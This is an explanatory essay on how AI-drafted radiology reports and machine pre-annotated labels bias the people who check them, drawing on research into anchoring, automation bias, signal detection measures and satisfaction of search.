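# How pre-drafted AI outputs bias the humans meant to verify them

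## What changes when a person checks a draft instead of doing the work?

In draft sign-off, one party writes a near-complete output and another checks, edits and approves it. AI systems now draft radiology reports, replies to patients, legal documents and computer code, and a human reviewer checks each draft and is responsible for the final version. The arrangement is older than AI. *RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard clinical practice for trainee radiologists to write preliminary reports that others then review.

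A radiologist might open a chest CT scan and find the report already drafted. The draft follows the layout used in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), with a few lines each on the lungs, the heart and vessels, the pleura (the lining around the lungs), the lymph nodes, the upper abdomen and the bones, then a short impression. Every line matches the scan except the one on the pleura, which lists small effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides when there is no fluid. Radiologists write that phrase every day, and the lines above and below it are correct. The radiologist has to notice the error and delete it before signing.

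A single wrong line is the usual form of a faulty draft, at least for chest X-rays. Radiologists who assessed reports for *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found a wrong sentence in 12.3% of the reports that the AI system MAIRA-X wrote, and in 11.0% of those that radiologists had written. Only 1.7% of the AI reports had more than one. So about six in seven of the faulty drafts contained just one wrong sentence, and a reviewer would pass roughly seven clean drafts for each faulty one. (The count includes slips of no clinical importance and leaves out missing findings, which the assessors recorded separately.)

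Having clinicians check AI drafts saves hospitals time and keeps a person responsible. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists who edited AI drafts of X-ray reports in live hospital work. The mean time per study was 159.8 seconds, compared with 189.2 before. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts clinical reasoning, where an identified and licensed clinician is accountable, with algorithmic advice, where accountability is spread across developers, deployers and users. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

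Having a person check a draft instead of doing the work assumes that they will notice whatever they would have noticed working unaided. If they do, the time saved is pure gain. One reason to doubt this is anchoring, the pull of a starting value or answer on the final judgement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report as an example of real-time oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

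The same assumption matters for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems whose output people cannot produce or check unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of scalable oversight as using AI to extend human judgement, which often means that a person judges material a machine has prepared.

### Errors in the draft and errors by the reviewer

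The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. If 100 drafts contain one wrong line each and the reviewer corrects 60 of those lines, the detection rate is 60%. Radiologists also use "detection" to mean finding disease in a scan. In an interview for Diagnostic Imaging's *Generative AI in Radiology* (2026), the physician Nina Kottler discussed research in which pre-drafted CT and X-ray reports improved detection, which probably means that radiologists found more abnormalities. They could do that and still miss more of the errors in the drafts.

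Reviewers can also raise false alarms, which means they change or reject parts of a draft that were correct. A reviewer who struck out every line of every report would remove all the false findings along with the true ones, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

An error of commission is something wrong in the draft, such as the effusion in the CT report or an invented citation in a legal brief. An error of omission is something missing that should be in the draft, such as an unreported lung nodule. A radiologist can catch the false effusion by checking that sentence against the scan, but catching the missing nodule requires searching the lungs as if there were no draft. The distinction is slightly less clear in radiology because a draft that misses an enlarged lymph node will often contain a stock line saying the nodes are normal. This still counts as an omission,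 since correcting it means adding a finding.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that includes the suspected cause, which is that people treat the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In that paper, omission and commission describe the user's mistakes. A doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a problem that the software did not flag, and a commission error by obeying a false alert. The definitions above use the same words for errors in the draft. A radiologist who signs the report with the false effusion has therefore let through the draft's commission error and also made a commission error in the paper's sense.

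A low detection rate can come from poor discrimination: the reviewer cannot tell wrong lines from right ones, perhaps because the scan is ambiguous or because the reviewer looked too briefly. It can also come from the reviewer's criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling something an error. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the detection rate, F the share of correct lines that the reviewer wrongly changes, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. In the simplest version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong lines, discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) are:

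d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of wrong lines and wrongly changes 16% of right ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell wrong lines from right ones, is about 2, and their c, which measures how much evidence they need before changing a line, is 0. After a month of good drafts, the same reviewer catches 50% and wrongly changes 2%. Their d′ is still about 2, but c has risen to about 1, so they catch fewer errors because they now want more evidence before changing a line. If they had caught 50% but still wrongly changed 16%, d′ would have halved, meaning they had become worse at telling the lines apart. A researcher who records only detection cannot distinguish these cases, though they probably call for different remedies. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious might reverse the rise in c, but it would do little for someone who is not looking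 at the source, such as a scan.

### Why average accuracy misleads

A figure for how often people reach the right answer with AI help is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = P(draft right) × accuracy when the draft is right + P(draft wrong) × accuracy when the draft is wrong

When few drafts are wrong, even a large change in how people handle those drafts has little effect on overall accuracy.

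To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a draft is right in 90% of 1,000 cases. People working without the draft are right in 80% of cases, whether the draft is right or wrong. People who see the draft are right in 98% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong.

| Cases with a correct final answer | Draft right (900 cases) | Draft wrong (100 cases) | Total |
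|---|---|---|---|
| People working without the draft | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| People working with the draft | 882 | 40 | 922 |
| Accepting every draft unread | 900 | 0 | 900 |

With drafts, the total rises from 800 to 922, but where the draft is wrong, the number of correct answers falls by half, from 80 to 40. Anyone who saw only the totals would recommend the drafts and miss this loss. The bottom row shows that reviewers repair 40 wrong drafts and spoil 18 right ones, so checking yields only 22 more correct answers per 1,000 cases than accepting every draft.

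The same behaviour can help or harm, depending on the quality of the drafts. If the reviewers kept their rates of 98% and 40% and fewer than about 69% of the drafts were right, people would do worse with drafts than alone. If more than about 95% were right, the reviewers would introduce more errors than they fixed, and accepting every draft unread would be more accurate. Real reviewers would probably adjust as the drafts changed. The average also treats every case as equally important, but a hospital would not weigh them equally if the 60 uncorrected drafts included the missed cancers.

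Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real judgements. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one form of help, a model split the question into smaller tasks and usually filled in answers for the rater to edit, which is close to signing off a draft. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. On questions the model got wrong working alone, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. On questions the model got right, accuracy was 11.5 points higher with help. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

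Their figures also differ from the invented example in that unaided raters were right on only 36.2% of the questions the model got wrong, far below their overall 62.5%. Questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. A researcher who compared aided people on the model's failures with unaided people on all the questions would therefore blame the help for the difficulty of the questions.

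### Low detection, reduced detection and a worse product

Studies of people approving drafts often treat three questions as one: whether reviewers catch few errors, whether they catch fewer than they would have without a draft, and whether the final product is worse. The answers can differ, and each question needs its own study design.

To find out whether detection is low, a researcher deliberately adds errors (seeded errors) to drafts and counts how many the reviewers correct. The researcher also counts how often they change correct passages, which gives the false alarm rate. This design needs no comparison group and is enough for some purposes. A hospital that knows how often its drafts are wrong, and what share of the errors its radiologists catch, can estimate how many errors will reach patients. But it cannot tell whether the drafts made the radiologists less observant, because people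 also miss many things when they work without drafts.

To show that drafts reduce error detection, a study needs a comparison in which people do the same task without a draft. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for software alerts, which are much smaller than drafts. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for simulated patients, and every scenario included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. Each student worked through some scenarios with no alerts, some with correct alerts and some with wrong alerts, which flagged a safe medicine and failed to flag the unsafe one. The students missed the unsafe medicine in 77.8% of scenarios with wrong alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 49.1% with no alerts. Because they missed nearly half of the errors without any alerts, the wrong alerts account for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8%.

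Researchers can also compare each reader's performance with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same twenty brain scans with and without AI findings, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false AI finding. Because both readings used the same scans, neither condition had harder cases.

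Full drafts make the comparison harder, because a radiologist working without a draft has no draft errors to detect. The researcher has to check instead whether unaided readers reported the nodule that the draft left out, and whether any of them reported the same false effusion. Unaided readers may often miss the nodule, because nodules are easy to overlook, but they should hardly ever invent that particular effusion. A false finding that survives review can therefore be attributed almost entirely to the draft, while a missing finding may be one the radiologist would have missed anyway.

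Comparing finished work can show whether the final product is worse, ideally with judges who do not know which reports began as drafts. Huang and colleagues had radiologists rate 800 final reports in this way and found no difference in clinical accuracy. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a prospective trial in which junior radiologists who edited AI drafts earned a mean quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. These results help a hospital decide whether to adopt drafts, but they do not show how often radiologists catch errors in the drafts, because a good draft also supplies correct findings that the radiologist would have missed, and these can outweigh the errors that slip through.

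Acosta and colleagues seeded one to three errors in half of their draft reports for 20 chest CT scans. Three readers then completed reports from either a draft or the standard template. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages do not give the share of seeded errors that the readers caught, because the independent radiologist who assessed the reports counted all remaining errors, whatever their origin. The experiment also compared one kind of pre-written text with another, since the template had a normal statement for each part of the chest that the reader had to overwrite wherever the scan was abnormal. A radiologist who leaves in the stock line about normal lymph nodes when one is enlarged has made much the same mistake as a reviewer who passes an omission in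 an AI draft.

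## Does starting from a given answer pull the final answer towards it?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers. In the best-known experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

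A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the two groups should have given much the same answers. The whole gap of 20 percentage points is therefore bias. Researchers often report such gaps as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference between the groups' estimates ÷ difference between their anchors

Here the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the anchors, and 100% if their estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

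### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. They saw the same pattern when people produced their own starting point. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Both medians were far below the right answer, 40,320.

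In the account Strack and Mussweiler (1997) describe, people stop adjusting too soon because they settle for the first acceptable value they reach. Since the range of acceptable values is wide, that value lies at the edge nearest the starting point. Suppose a draft CT report gives the diameter of a lung nodule as 14 mm, and the radiologist would accept anything from 8 to 11 mm. The radiologist would lower the figure to 11 mm and stop. If the draft had given 11 mm, they would have left it alone. Reviewers would then leave plausible errors in place and only partly correct implausible ones. Extra time should help by allowing more adjustment.

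In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested that last prediction. In their version of the model, a person moves away from the anchor in jumps of equal size, with a pause before each one, until they reach their maximum number of jumps. Anyone who runs out of time before then should stay closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of about half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more for rivers with high hints than for equally long rivers with low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly widen the gap. This first study may have been a weak test, because although people with the limit spent about half as long on the task, most answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, and they did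 not report feeling more hurried.

The other main explanation is that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes an experiment in which Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether Germany's mean annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C. People given 5°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow", while those given 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun".

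On this account, a radiologist who reads a draft that mentions small effusions will look for signs of fluid, and may take a faint shadow as confirmation. Spending more time collecting support for the draft would not help, but looking for evidence against it should. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring weakened when they prompted people to think about how an item differed from the anchor. Prompts to think about similarities made no difference, presumably because people were already doing that.

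Both explanations are disputed. Röseler and colleagues consider the selective-recall account falsified as well, whereas *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* defends both. Anchoring itself is better established than its cause, but it weakened or vanished when Röseler and colleagues had people use a visual scale or choose between two options instead of typing a number. Englich (2006) notes that in earlier experiments neither motivation to be accurate nor a warning beforehand reduced anchoring.

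### Experts with the evidence in front of them

Most people know little about the membership of the United Nations, and the subjects could not look it up, whereas a radiologist reviewing a draft has years of training and can see the scan. Northcraft and Neale (1987) came closer to the radiologist's situation when they asked estate agents and students to tour a house and appraise it. Chapman and Johnson recount that both groups still gave higher appraisals when the listing price was higher.

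In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019) report an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. The listing price therefore influenced the agents less than the students, but still strongly. Both figures are well above the 36% for the wheel of fortune, possibly because sellers normally set a listing price with the value of the house in mind, so following it is not entirely a mistake.

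### Correcting labels that software has produced

Researchers who build language software need large amounts of text labelled by people, for instance with the part of speech of every word. To save effort, they often have a program label the text first and ask people to correct the labels, which they call pre-annotation. This is a small-scale form of draft sign-off in which the people correcting the labels can see the source text, and researchers can compare the corrected labels with ones that people produced from scratch.

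Early evidence favoured correcting a program's labels over labelling by hand. Marcus and colleagues (1993) compared the two while building the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of labelled English text. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports that labelling by hand took twice as long in that comparison, with twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors.

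Fort and Sagot then varied the quality of the program by training eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators worked on sentences from the Penn Treebank. In one experiment, both labelled 50 sentences by hand and later edited a tagger's labels for the same sentences. The labels came from the best tagger for one half of the sentences and from a poor one for the other.

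| Accuracy of final labels | By hand | Editing the best tagger (96.4% accurate) | By hand | Editing a poor tagger (81.6% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Annotator 2, the weaker of the two, improved with either tagger. Annotator 1 gained nothing from the good labels and did worse with the poor ones, making mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. The numbers are small, since each half contained just over 500 words and Annotator 1's drop was about twelve words. But both annotators had already labelled these sentences, which should have made editing them easier.

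The two annotators took about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to label ten sentences by hand, but only about 2.5 minutes each to edit the best tagger's labels. Their agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance) rose from 0.947 by hand to 0.983 with the best tagger, and was almost unchanged, at 0.944, with the poor one.

The kind of error changed too. Annotator 1 made more scattered mistakes when tagging by hand and more systematic ones when editing the best tagger's labels. The systematic mistakes were typically past participles marked as adjectives, an error this tagger often makes. Fort and Sagot may have missed some errors of this sort, because they scored the annotators against the Penn Treebank's labels, which also came from people correcting a program's output.

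*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used a design close to the wheel of fortune experiment, because different people started from different answers to the same problem. The annotators were five students with months of training and practice. Their task included parsing, which means linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically and naming the relation. For each of 360 sentences, one student worked from scratch, a second reviewed the first student's result, and a third and fourth each reviewed the output of a different parsing program, Turbo or RBG. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations. They had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, so they could not approve a line by skipping it.

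Turbo's output differed on 17.7% of words from the version that students wrote and reviewed, but students who edited Turbo's output changed only 10.8% of its words. For RBG, the figures were 18.0% and 12.1%. Some of these differences are legitimate, since trained annotators also disagree with each other, but that cannot explain why each edited version was closer to the output it started from. Turbo's output matched the version edited from it on 89.2% of words, and the version edited from RBG's output on 84.4%. Berzak and colleagues assigned students to these roles at random, so the gap of nearly five points comes from where the editors started.

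They also tested whether the edited versions were worse. The fifth student ranked the competing answers wherever they differed, without knowing their source. The student-written version ranked higher than the edited Turbo version in 64% of disagreements about which word a given word depends on, and higher than the edited RBG version in 61%. The share rose to about 78% where a reviewer had approved a link that appeared in only one program's output and not in the student-written version, and fell to 58% where both programs had made the same choice.

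Marcus and colleagues found that editing improved quality, which seems to contradict this result, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Marcus and colleagues compared edited labels with one person's unreviewed work, while Berzak and colleagues compared a reviewed machine draft with a human draft reviewed by a second person. The Berzak result shows that weaknesses in a draft remain after review, but it does not show that one person working alone would have done better than one person editing. Berzak and colleagues did not report how long either method took.

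Language models can now suggest labels for much more interpretive material. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label 400 excerpts from community conversations, half from New York and half from Boston. The main results come from the New York excerpts, which were about health and vaccine decisions. Workers labelled these from a list of themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, either without help or with labels suggested by a language model (GPT-4 or Llama).

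Without help, a majority of the five workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. This difference would change a researcher's conclusions. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19.

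Workers given GPT-4's suggested labels took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers. Accuracy is harder to judge because these labels have no agreed right answer. Workers did equally well with and without suggestions on a few check questions, but Schroeder and colleagues had picked those questions because nearly everyone agreed on them, so they could not reveal errors on the ambiguous excerpts.

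### Why agreement between editors is weak evidence

In the same study, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers applied rose from 8% without help to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Researchers usually take high agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, which is reasonable when people work independently, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. But people who edit the same draft can agree because they have all left the same mistake in place.

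A simple model shows how little their agreement reveals. Suppose a share e of a draft's labels is wrong. Two editors each correct a share d of the wrong labels, independently of each other, and neither raises any false alarms. They then disagree only where one of them corrects an error and the other misses it:

agreement = 1 − 2e × d × (1 − d)

If 10% of the draft labels are wrong, two editors who each catch 90% of the errors will agree on 98.2% of labels, and so will two editors who each catch 10%. The first pair's labels are 99% accurate and the second pair's are 91% accurate, but nobody could tell from the agreement rate which pair was more accurate. Two people working from scratch, each with 91% accuracy, would agree on only about 83% of labels if their mistakes were independent. Statistics that correct for chance, like the one Fort and Sagot used, do not solve this problem because they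 adjust for lucky guesses, not for a shared starting point.

Berzak and colleagues measured agreement between two students who separately parsed 300 sentences of newspaper text from scratch. The students agreed on 88.3% of words, and agreement rose to 90.3% after a different reviewer checked each version. Because the reviewers worked from different drafts, this increase is better evidence of quality than agreement between people who share a draft.

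The same reasoning applies when people use edited output to grade the system that wrote the draft. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, which penalises wrong and missing labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical in both cases. A hospital that judged a drafting system by how rarely radiologists changed its reports would risk overrating the system in the same way.

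### A draft is more informative than a wheel of fortune

Because the wheel's number is arbitrary, any movement towards it is an error. A draft usually contains real information, so some movement towards it is correct. How much depends on how reliable the draft is compared with the reviewer. If both make independent errors that average out to zero, the most accurate combined estimate gives the draft this weight:

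weight on the draft = reviewer's error variance ÷ (reviewer's error variance + draft's error variance)

Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule at 10 mm and the draft gives 14 mm. If the two are equally reliable, the draft deserves a weight of one half and the best estimate is 12 mm. A radiologist who gave that answer in an anchoring experiment would have an index of 50%, even though they had weighted the draft correctly. A wheel of fortune has no reliability, so its proper weight is zero. A study therefore has to measure accuracy as well as the size of the pull to show that drafts do harm. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, for example, Annotator 2 moved towards the best tagger's labels and became more accurate.

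But the formula assumes that the reviewer forms an independent view before combining it with the draft. If the selective-recall account is right, reading "14 mm" first might lead the radiologist to measure 12 mm instead of 10. Averaging that with the draft gives 13 mm, which in effect counts the draft twice.

People seem to take some account of how good a starting point is. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that annotators of an Alsatian dialect adapted their correction effort to the perceived quality of the pre-annotation. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie cite work by Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna suggesting that reasonable anchors influence people more than unreasonable ones. Even if it is sensible to check good drafts less, a reviewer's impression of the whole draft will not show which line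 is wrong, because an invented effusion looks as reasonable as the correct findings around it.

Part-of-speech tagging also differs from report writing in that every word needs a label, so the tagger can get a word wrong but cannot leave one out. Fort and Sagot cite an earlier study by Fort and colleagues (2009) on marking the names of people, places and other entities in text, where a program can miss a name. That study concluded that annotators favoured what the program had already marked and failed to notice the names it had missed. A radiologist checking a draft for unreported findings faces much the same task. Radiologists were missing findings in this way long before AI drafts, and they call this satisfaction of search.

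## Does one finding make radiologists miss the next?

Satisfaction of search means missing a further abnormality after finding a first one. For example, a radiologist who spots a broken collarbone on a chest X-ray might overlook a small tumour in the lung below it. The idea goes back to a 1962 paper by W. J. Tuddenham, who thought radiologists stopped looking because the first finding satisfied their search for meaning in the image. Researchers did not test this explanation until about 30 years later, according to a 2021 review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

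It is hard to tell from hospital records whether finding one abnormality makes radiologists miss another. X-rays with two abnormalities differ in many ways from X-rays with one, and a radiologist who misses the fainter of the two might have missed it even if it had been alone.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues took chest X-rays with real abnormalities, which they called native lesions, and made a second version of each by adding a simulated lung nodule elsewhere in the image. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers scored only the detection of native lesions. Because these lesions were identical in the two versions, any difference in detection had to come from the nodule.

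They also had to distinguish poorer detection from greater caution. In such experiments, readers rate their confidence in each finding, and researchers use the ratings to draw an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the criterion for reporting a finding loosens. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. On average, the area for native lesions was significantly smaller when the X-ray also contained a nodule (p = 0.025).

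The effect was moderate. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) later reanalysed the early experiments. At a middling level of confidence, radiologists had reported about 52% of native lesions without the added nodule and 45% with it, so they missed nearly half of these lesions even without the distraction.

### Did the radiologists stop looking?

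Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten readers and found that they spent the same total time on images with two lesions, one or none. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds, and readers found the nodule at 18 seconds on average and the native lesion at 25 seconds. If the first finding ended the search, readers should have finished sooner when there was a nodule to find.

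The radiologists might still have spent that time looking in the wrong places, so the group then recorded eye movements. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists read ten chest X-rays with and without a nodule. When they missed a native lesion on an X-ray with a nodule, they had looked at the area around it for an average of 9.4 seconds. That is almost as long as the 9.5 seconds they looked before reporting a native lesion on an X-ray without a nodule. Ten X-rays is a small sample, but Adamo and colleagues describe a similar result from Samuel and colleagues (1995), whose readers had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

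A radiologist who looks at a lesion but does not report it may have failed to recognise it, or may have noticed it and judged it harmless. To distinguish these, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were looking at and what seemed suspicious. Talking made the effect smaller, possibly because it led readers to search more deliberately. Most of the remaining misses were failures of recognition.

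Partly because of this work, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejects the idea that radiologists stop searching early as incorrect, but notes that the name "satisfaction of search" has stuck. *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2025 news article from the Radiological Society of North America, still uses the old definition, describing satisfaction of search as ending a review prematurely.

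Newer evidence suggests that early stopping does play some part. Total reading time includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the nodule, so it can stay the same even when the radiologist spends less time searching everything else. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 experiment with CT scans, whose many slices let researchers time each part of the search. When a nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others.

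Hollingworth and colleagues then ran an experiment that excluded reporting time. They hid semi-transparent faces, some obvious and some faint, in photographs of forests and asked 60 people with no radiology training to find them. People found 58.3% of the faint faces when these appeared alone and 48.1% when the same scene also contained an obvious face. In scenes where they missed the faint face, they searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an obvious one.

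People who stopped searching sooner after finding an obvious face also tended to show a larger effect, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.32). The study used forest scenes rather than X-rays, and its instructions set a pace of 30 seconds per image, which may have encouraged people to move on. Early stopping can cause some of these misses, but the eye-tracking results show that it cannot explain most misses on chest X-rays.

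### Similar targets and limited attention

Researchers have proposed two other explanations. One is that finding an abnormality prepares people to see more of the same kind, so that they overlook anything different. A radiologist who has just found a nodule would notice another nodule but miss a cracked rib. The other is that the first finding uses up attention or working memory, leaving less for the rest of the image.

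Most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as finding the letter T among many Ls. Students with no medical training also show the effect in these tasks, so it is not limited to radiology. Adamo and colleagues review the results and prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses" for the effect.

A simulated baggage check with close to 100 kinds of target supports the bias towards similar targets. People missed fewer second targets when these had the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and they missed the fewest when the two were identical. Finding the first target still made them miss some identical ones, so the bias cannot fully explain the misses.

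Several experiments support the explanation based on attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen once they found it, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of it. Clutter around a target did not affect detection when it was the only target, but did when people had already found another. People were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after landing on the first, when a known lapse in attention called the attentional blink occurs.

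Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three explanations covers all the results. All three could also apply to the same reading, with a radiologist stopping a little early, looking mostly for nodules and having less attention to spare.

### A smaller effect, and then a different one

Some published estimates of the effect are too large because of how researchers selected trials. Many laboratory studies compared only the trials in which people found the obvious target first with all the trials in which the faint target was alone. This leaves out the trials in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining ones are harder than average, and detection would look worse even if the first target had no influence. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) presents a correction. On one data set that Adamo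 and colleagues discuss, the correction reduced the difference from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95, which is still a large effect.

The radiology experiments are less exposed to this problem because several counted every case. But Becker and colleagues cite one of Berbaum's later studies in which the effect became statistically significant only after the analysis excluded some cases.

In 2015, Berbaum and colleagues repeated the chest X-ray experiment with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 X-rays with and without an added nodule. This time the nodule did not affect how well they could tell abnormal from normal (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). They spent just as long on each image. The reanalysis of the film experiments found the same reluctance, along with the loss of accuracy.

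Krupinski found this shift again in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. When a nodule was added, the detection rate for other abnormalities fell from 39% to 33%, and the false positive rate fell from 10% to 5%. Signal detection measures calculated from these rates show discrimination (d′) rising from about 1.0 to 1.2 and the criterion (c) from about 0.8 to 1.0. The radiologists were no worse at recognising abnormalities, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

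Berbaum and colleagues do not know why the effect changed, but suggest that radiologists' training and practice may have changed. These radiologists missed more real abnormalities but made half as many false reports, so their stricter criterion is not clearly a mistake. Whether patients are better off depends on how serious the missed abnormalities are and how much harm false reports do.

### How often it happens in hospitals

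In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) attributed 22% of real-world errors to satisfaction of search, which is the figure usually cited. According to *Errors in Radiology* (Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010 in which the diagnosis had been delayed, and found 1,269 errors. The largest category, at 42%, was under-reading, in which an abnormality was visible but the radiologist did not report it. Satisfaction of report, or repeating a colleague's reading, accounted for 6%.

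*Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives 44% for satisfaction of search from the same data. The 22% and 44% figures are probably shares of different totals, since 22% of 1,269 errors is about 279 and 44% of 656 examinations is about 289.

The two radiologists assigned the categories by consensus, after the fact. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives an example of such a case. A radiologist reading a CT scan reported cancer that had spread to the lungs and lymph nodes, but did not report a further tumour in the pancreas. Brady defines the category as cases where the radiologist "fails to continue to look for additional abnormalities". A reviewer looking at the scan and the report years later can see that the report includes one finding and omits another, but not where the radiologist looked or for how long. The reviewer also cannot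 tell whether the radiologist would have found the pancreatic tumour if it had been the only abnormality.

In the forest experiment, untrained participants missed 51.9% of the faint faces that appeared with an obvious one, and 41.7% of the same faces when they appeared alone. So the obvious face accounts for only about a fifth of the misses in scenes with two faces. Anyone using Kim and Mansfield's classification could have attributed all of these misses to satisfaction of search. Their 22% is better read as the share of errors in which a radiologist reported one abnormality and missed another. The first finding probably caused a much smaller share. Kim and Mansfield also used cases that the hospital had picked for its problem case conferences, which may not represent everyday errors.

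### From a first lesion to a draft

Someone reviewing a draft that lists a lung nodule is in a similar position to a radiologist who has just found one. If the draft leaves out a rib fracture, satisfaction of search predicts that the nodule will make the reviewer more likely to miss the fracture. But unlike the radiologist, the reviewer did not have to find the nodule, and the draft implies that everything it does not mention is normal.

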